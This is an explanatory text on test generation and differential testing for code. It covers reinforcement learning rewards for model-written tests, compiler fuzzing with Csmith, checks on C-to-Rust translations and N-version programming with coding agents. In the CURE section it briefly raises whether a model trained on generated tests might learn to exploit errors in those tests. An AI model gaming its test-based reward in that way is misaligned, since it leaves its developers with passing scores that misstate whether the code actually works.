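Reinforcement learning can also train a model to write tests. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model both to solve problems and to write tests that expose its own mistakes, a method they call Test Cases Scaling.

Suppose the model writes a test with input x and expected output y. Let C* be a known correct solution and C a wrong program that the model wrote recently. The reward for the test is:

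R = 1 if C*(x) = y and C(x) ≠ y, and otherwise R = 0

The test also mustn't copy an example from the problem description. These are the rewards for four tests when C is the median function that never sorts:

| Test | Correct function returns | Unsorted function returns | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 4, 9] should give 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| [3, 1, 2] should give 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| [3, 1, 2] should give 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
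| [3, 1, 2] should give 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both conditions are necessary. If the reward required only that the wrong program fail, a test with an absurd expected output would earn it every time. If it required only that the correct solution pass, the model could keep writing trivial tests.

At first, a weak model almost never meets both conditions, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. Xu and colleagues therefore began by rewarding any test that the correct solution passed. Once about 75% of the tests met that condition, they switched to the full reward.

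These are LiveCodeBench results for a model with 7 billion parameters. In the last column, the model wrote 32 programs and one test for each, and the method chose the program that passed the most tests.

| Training | One attempt | Best of 32, chosen by the model's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.56% | 43.01% |
| Supervised training on fixed examples | 32.14% | 44.67% |
| Test Cases Scaling | 37.03% | 48.79% |

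The programs improved too, so the last column alone doesn't show that the tests did. Better evidence comes from comparing the tests with a separate scoring model at choosing among the same programs. Before training, the two did about equally well, at 42.65% for the scoring model and 43.01% for the tests. After training, the tests were clearly better, at 48.79% compared with 43.01%. Xu and colleagues also trained a smaller model only to write programs. Its solutions improved, but its tests were little help in choosing among them.

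They prove a bound on how often this way of choosing goes wrong. Let a be the share of tests that the correct solution fails, and let d be the share that the correct solution passes and a given wrong program fails. If d is greater than a for every wrong program, at least one of the N programs is correct and the K tests are independent, the chance of choosing a wrong program is at most:

(N − 1) × e^(−K(d − a)²/2)

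With 32 programs, a = 0.1 and d = 0.3, it takes about 320 tests to bring the bound below 5%. With 32 tests, as in the experiment, the bound is greater than 1 and guarantees nothing, though the method may still work well. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a model that misreads a problem can make the same mistake in many of its tests.

### Learning from trusted tests instead of a solution

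Test Cases Scaling needs a correct solution for every training problem. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CURE, which needs only some trusted tests. The model writes 16 programs and 16 new tests for each problem, and CURE treats the programs that pass all the trusted tests as correct.

A new test that accepts all the correct programs earns one point for each wrong program it rejects. A test that rejects any correct program instead loses one point for each wrong program it accepts. Suppose 6 of the 16 programs are correct. A test that accepts those 6 and rejects 7 of the 10 wrong ones scores 7. A test that rejects a correct program and accepts 3 wrong ones scores −3. A test that accepts every program or rejects every program scores 0.

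Wang and colleagues trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. On average across five benchmarks, the share of the models' tests that were correct rose by 37.8 percentage points. The share of problems they solved in one attempt rose by 5.3 points. When the models used 16 of their own tests to choose among 16 programs, this share rose by 9.0 points.

They also tried a simpler reward, which gave a test 1 if it accepted all the correct programs and 0 otherwise. This led to more permissive tests. Wrong programs passed correct tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under the full reward.

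Even after training, between 8% and 27% of the 14-billion-parameter model's tests were wrong, depending on the benchmark. If a program has to pass every test, the chance of rejecting a correct program rises quickly with the number of tests, as it does with flaky tests. Choosing the program that passes the most tests is less sensitive to these errors, because a few wrong tests won't necessarily change which program ranks first.

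Generated tests can still work as a training reward. Wang and colleagues rewarded a larger model using tests written by a trained 4-billion-parameter model, and the larger model improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. The run lasted only 150 steps, so it doesn't show whether a model would learn to exploit errors in the tests during longer training.

### Tests derived from faulty programs

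Wrong programs can also help build a better fixed test suite before training starts. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this for about 3,300 contest problems.

For each problem, the researchers had a model write many faulty programs. They kept those that passed some but not all of the original tests, and only one from each group that failed exactly the same tests. They then gave the model batches of these programs and had it write tests to expose the faults. A separate program, also written by a model, discarded inputs that broke the problem's rules. The researchers ran a reference solution to get the expected outputs, and dropped any test that no faulty program failed.

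Many of the remaining tests exposed the same faults. The researchers grouped tests that caught similar sets of programs and picked some from each group, which left about 200 tests per problem.

They then trained Qwen3-32B on the problems with different test suites as the reward. These are the LiveCodeBench scores:

| Tests used as the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Original CodeContests+ tests | 65.41 |
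| Tests written directly by a model | 65.75 |
| Tests made with the HardTests method | 65.25 |
| CodeContests-O | 66.21 |
| Tests derived from faulty programs | 68.39 |

The other four suites gave scores within a point of each other, so a lead of more than two points over the best of them is large by comparison. Most of the gain came from the tests. Zhang and colleagues also gave a small reward to programs that passed only some tests, but the score was still 67.84 without it.

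The partial reward is meant to allow for any faulty tests that remain, but it gives a correct program little protection against them. A program that passes all 200 tests earns 1.1, and one that passes 199 earns just under 0.1, so a single faulty test removes more than 90% of a correct program's reward.

Contest problems suit these methods because they usually include a reference solution and specify exactly which inputs are allowed, whereas requests for new software often do neither.

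## Differential testing: comparing two programs

Without an expected answer, a tester can still compare one program with another. In differential testing, the tester gives the same inputs to two or more programs that should behave alike, and examines every input where their outputs differ. If the specification allows only one answer for that input, at least one of the programs is wrong. For example, the median function that never sorts returns 1 on [3, 1, 2], while a correct function returns 2. The tester has to work out the right answer only when the programs disagree.

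PatchDiff used this method to compare agents' patches with reference patches. Metamorphic relations are similar, but they compare several runs of one program.

### Random programs for C compilers

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how the computer company Digital tested C compilers this way. A generator wrote random C programs, several compilers translated them, and a harness compared what the compiled programs printed. Random characters make poor tests because a compiler rejects them almost immediately, so McKeeman worked up through seven levels of input, from random characters to valid programs that resembled real ones.

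One compiler rejected the valid expression `1 == 1 == 1`. Another treated the condition in `if (1.1)` as false, although any number except zero counts as true in C. A declaration with 10,000 nested parentheses crashed the server.

The generated programs were typically 500 to 600 lines long, so the harness shrank each one that exposed a problem, much as Hypothesis shrinks a list that makes a test fail. The shrunken program was often only a few lines long, though shrinking could take more than 10,000 compilations.

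Two correct compilers can also disagree, because C allows any result after undefined behaviour and leaves some other choices to the compiler. When the harness found a difference, it reran the program with a check around each arithmetic operation and discarded the test if the program had broken one of C's rules.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) avoided most of these false alarms by generating programs that have only one correct result. Their tool, Csmith, had to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 cases where C lets the compiler choose. Each program prints a checksum, a number computed from its variables. If a program prints one checksum when compiled by two compilers and a different one when compiled by a third, the third compiler is probably wrong.

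Over three years, the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC got this function wrong:

```
int foo(void) {
    signed char x = 1;
    unsigned char y = 255;
    return x > y;
}
```

The function should return 0, because 1 is not greater than 255, but the compiled code returned 1.

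Adding the random programs to GCC's and LLVM's own test suites hardly increased coverage, yet the programs exposed bugs that those suites had missed. CompCert did best. Testing that used about six years of processor time found no case in which the version in development in early 2011 generated wrong code.

### Testing a translation against the original

McKeeman also recommended differential testing when a new program replaces an old one and has to behave the same way. One example is translation from C to Rust, which people want mainly for Rust's memory safety. The original C program serves as the oracle.

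*Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical harness. The harness turns random bytes from a fuzzer into arguments and global variables, calls the C and Rust functions with them, and compares the results. If the results differ, the model gets the input and tries again. If the fuzzer finds no difference before a time limit, the translation counts as a success. Weiss and colleagues consider this strong evidence for small functions like theirs, but not a proof.

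Many translation systems report a success rate based on this kind of check. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) surveyed 34 systems that use language models and re-tested the 11 that had published both the original C and their Rust translations in a suitable form. Scripts generated inputs such as extreme integers, unusual files and combinations of command-line options. A harness ran both versions on these inputs and compared every output.

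If the C code has undefined behaviour on an input, no Rust result can be called wrong. Hassnain therefore counted a difference only if the C code passed checks by two tools that detect memory errors and undefined behaviour, under both GCC and Clang. The C code also had to give the same results at three optimisation levels, and with both signed and unsigned characters. In one experiment, 30 seconds of fuzzing reported failures in 24 of 36 defective functions, but only six of those reports showed a difference on an input where the C code was well defined.

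Hassnain then traced each difference to its cause in the Rust code and counted all differences with the same cause as one defect. All eleven systems had published defective translations, with 160 defects in total. Of these, 93 caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs:

- The command `tail -c 3` should print the last three bytes of a file, but the translation prints the last three lines.
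- A function that should pack four bytes into one number adds them instead, so 24, 211, 56 and 46 give 337 rather than 775,475,992.

Most of the other defects involve malformed or extreme inputs. For example, C's usual functions for reading numbers accept a leading space, as in " 12", while Rust's usual method rejects it. In 12 cases, the Rust code followed a bug fix or a recorded expected output instead of the C code. These count as defects because the C code is the oracle, even if a user might prefer the Rust version.

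The defects appeared in 126 of the nearly 1,000 translations tested, about 13%. The true share is probably higher, because the harnesses miss some bugs. When Hassnain planted small bugs in translations that had agreed with the C, the harnesses caught between 20% and 91% of these, depending on the system.

### Checks that never made the comparison

The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the 126 defective translations. For 81 of these, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect. Two systems account for 74 of the 86, so the total is weak evidence about a typical system.

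Three other checks compared only part of the result. In one, a test for a poker program printed that it had failed but exited with the success code, and the check read only the exit code. Another ran compressed files through a repair tool before comparing them, which hid their errors.

VERT used a fuzzer and the model checker Kani, which tries to prove that an assertion holds for every input up to some limit. VERT's harness ran the Rust on the fixed value 12, let n be 0 or 1 for a copy of the C, and then asserted that the results were equal. Kani never reached that assertion, so the check passed without comparing the results. VERT's records contain 90 passes of this kind, 21 of them for defective translations.

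One of the defective functions computes hexagonal numbers. The C version returns n(2n − 1), but the Rust version returns n², so for n = 3 they give 15 and 9. A test that ran both versions on the same n and reached the assertion could still miss the defect, because the formulas agree when n is 0 or 1.

Feeding the check a translation known to be wrong would have exposed the problem with the assertion. Only one of the 34 systems in the survey had tested its check that way.

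An agent can also search directly for inputs on which two programs behave differently. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (Li, Li et al., 2025) describes a system in which one agent translates a C program into Rust and another builds a differential fuzzer to find such inputs. The first agent then fixes the translation. On six programs, ten rounds of this raised the pass rate on separate validation tests from 89.2% to 98.2%.

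Li and colleagues also tried a version in which the second agent only wrote tests to increase coverage. On 57 other programs, translations from this coverage version passed 58.4% of the tests written by the version that searched for disagreements, while translations from that version passed 95.1% of the coverage tests. The 58.4% figure exaggerates how bad the translations were, because the agent had chosen those tests for their difficulty. Still, the coverage tests missed many differences despite their high coverage.

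### Comparing formulas instead of outputs

Fuzzing tries one input at a time. *RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) instead uses symbolic execution, which runs a function on symbols that stand for unknown values. If a function adds 40 to its input `cp`, the result is the expression `cp + 40`. RustAssure runs the C and Rust versions this way with KLEE, represents each output expression as a graph, and counts the edits needed to turn one graph into the other. If no edits are needed, it treats the outputs as equivalent.

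Comparing programs symbolically can reveal a mistake that depends on an unusual value. One C function stored a new block size whenever its pointer was valid, but the Rust version stored it only if the old size wasn't zero. The extra condition appeared in the symbolic result.

When GPT-4o translated the functions in five C programs and libraries, 89.8% of the translations compiled, and 72% of their output values matched the originals. The other 28% aren't necessarily wrong, because Bai and Palit compared the values by representing them as graphs, and equal expressions such as n(2n − 1) and 2n² − n have different graphs. A logical solver could recognise that the two are equal, but they chose graphs because graphs were simpler to implement.

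A match isn't a full proof either, although Bai and Palit write that symbolic execution can guarantee correctness by exploring all paths. Their runs stopped after three hours and reached between 72% and 96% of the Rust instructions, depending on the program and model. RustAssure also gives some inputs a fixed size and replaces calls to other functions with unknown values.

Bai and Palit reviewed the translations of two libraries by hand and found no bugs that RustAssure had missed. Hassnain later found one in GPT-4o's translation of libcsv, which reads tables stored as text. In one mode, the C library distinguishes an empty field from a quoted empty field, as in `a,,b` and `a,"",b`, but the Rust translation treats them the same. The library reports each field by calling a function that the user supplies. RustAssure replaces such calls, so it couldn't detect the difference, and it had recorded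 no verdict for the affected function.

### Programs that share a mistake

Newly requested code usually has no original to compare it with. A developer can ask for several programs and compare them with each other, but this only exposes mistakes that they don't share. Suppose two models both interpret "median" as the middle element of the list as given, and one writes `xs[len(xs) // 2]` in Python while the other writes `xs[xs.len() / 2]` in Rust. The two programs agree on every non-empty list, so differential testing won't reveal the error. If a third program sorts its list first, a majority vote will reject the correct answer whenever the first two are wrong.

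Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams each write their own version of a program, and the system runs all the versions and votes on their outputs. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, a given pair of versions will both fail on one input in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

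Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But the programs failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight of them failed. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people who work separately would still make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, such as boundary cases.

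Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the first 200 tests. In the million-test run, two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

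Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in a million inputs for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. The improvement would have been far larger if the programs had failed independently. A vote can go wrong only if at least two of the three programs fail, and if each fails independently at rate p, the chance of this is at most 3p². With p = 0.000387, that is less than one failure in a million inputs.

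The average of 131 also combines two very different kinds of group. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The others failed on an average of about 416 inputs each, nearly all of the 429 inputs where any programs failed together. Whether a vote worked therefore depended mainly on whether two of its three programs had the same common fault.

Programs can also look very different and still share a fault. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that measuring how much generated programs vary doesn't show whether they fail independently.

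Voting seems to work better for compilers. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They suggest this is because compilers use very different internal representations of programs. C's standard is also much more detailed than most requests for code, so two teams are less likely to misread it in the same way.

### Agreement as a training reward

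In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used agreement between programs to train models on problems without tests. For each problem, the model wrote ten inputs without expected outputs, then 16 programs. Each program ran on these inputs and on any examples in the problem statement, and its score was the share of inputs on which it gave the most common output. If nine programs return 1 for the median of [3, 1, 2] and seven return the correct answer, 2, only the nine wrong programs get credit for that input.

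Low scores were more reliable than high ones. On LiveCodeBench, 26% of the untrained Qwen3-4B's programs were correct. About 56% of programs with a perfect score were correct, so agreement was useful evidence but far from a guarantee. Only 8% of programs that scored 0.5 or less were correct.

Xu and colleagues therefore ignored the better-scoring half of each group and trained the model mainly to avoid programs like those in the lower half. They also added a penalty to stop its output from becoming too random. These are the LiveCodeBench results for Qwen3-4B:

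| Training reward | Correct in one attempt | At least one correct in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 34.4% |
| Agreement, used directly | 27.8% | 30.9% |
| Agreement, lower half only | 36.7% | 46.3% |
| The problems' public tests | 33.8% | 35.4% |

Rewarding agreement directly helped a little with single attempts but made the model less likely to find a correct answer in 16 attempts. The researchers attribute this to less varied programs and to wrong programs that were rewarded for agreeing with each other. Using only the lower half worked much better and beat training on the public tests.

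The models trained on the same LiveCodeBench problems used to score them, but without access to the tests. They also improved on other problems, with Qwen3-4B's single-attempt success rate on CodeContests rising from 25.1% to 42.1%. All the benchmarks consist of contest-style problems, which usually specify the output precisely. Agreement may be a worse guide to correctness when a request allows several reasonable answers.

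### When two correct programs disagree

Two programs can disagree because the request is incomplete, even if neither has a bug. For example, a request for "the median" doesn't specify which convention to use for a list of even length. Python's standard library has three functions for this case. For [1, 2, 3, 4], `median` returns 2.5, `median_low` returns 2 and `median_high` returns 3. Two programs could follow different conventions and both be defensible, so the person who wrote the request has to choose. Excluding lists of even length from the comparison would avoid the false alarm, but it would also hide any real mistakes on those lists.

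Rounding also causes disagreements. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. McKeeman dealt with this by printing only a few digits. For four of the eleven translation systems, Hassnain ignored differences of up to one part in a million, or up to 0.000001 for numbers smaller than 1. Under this rule, a function that returns 0 when the answer is 0.0000005 would pass, which could matter if the program works with very small quantities.

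Allowing a small difference in the output doesn't help when the output is true or false. One condition in Knight and Leveson's program checks whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. If the points only just fit, a rounding difference in the last digit can change the answer from true to false. An earlier experiment with the same problem had produced false disagreements this way. Knight and Leveson therefore gave every programmer the same function for comparing numbers to limited precision and told them to use it for all such comparisons.
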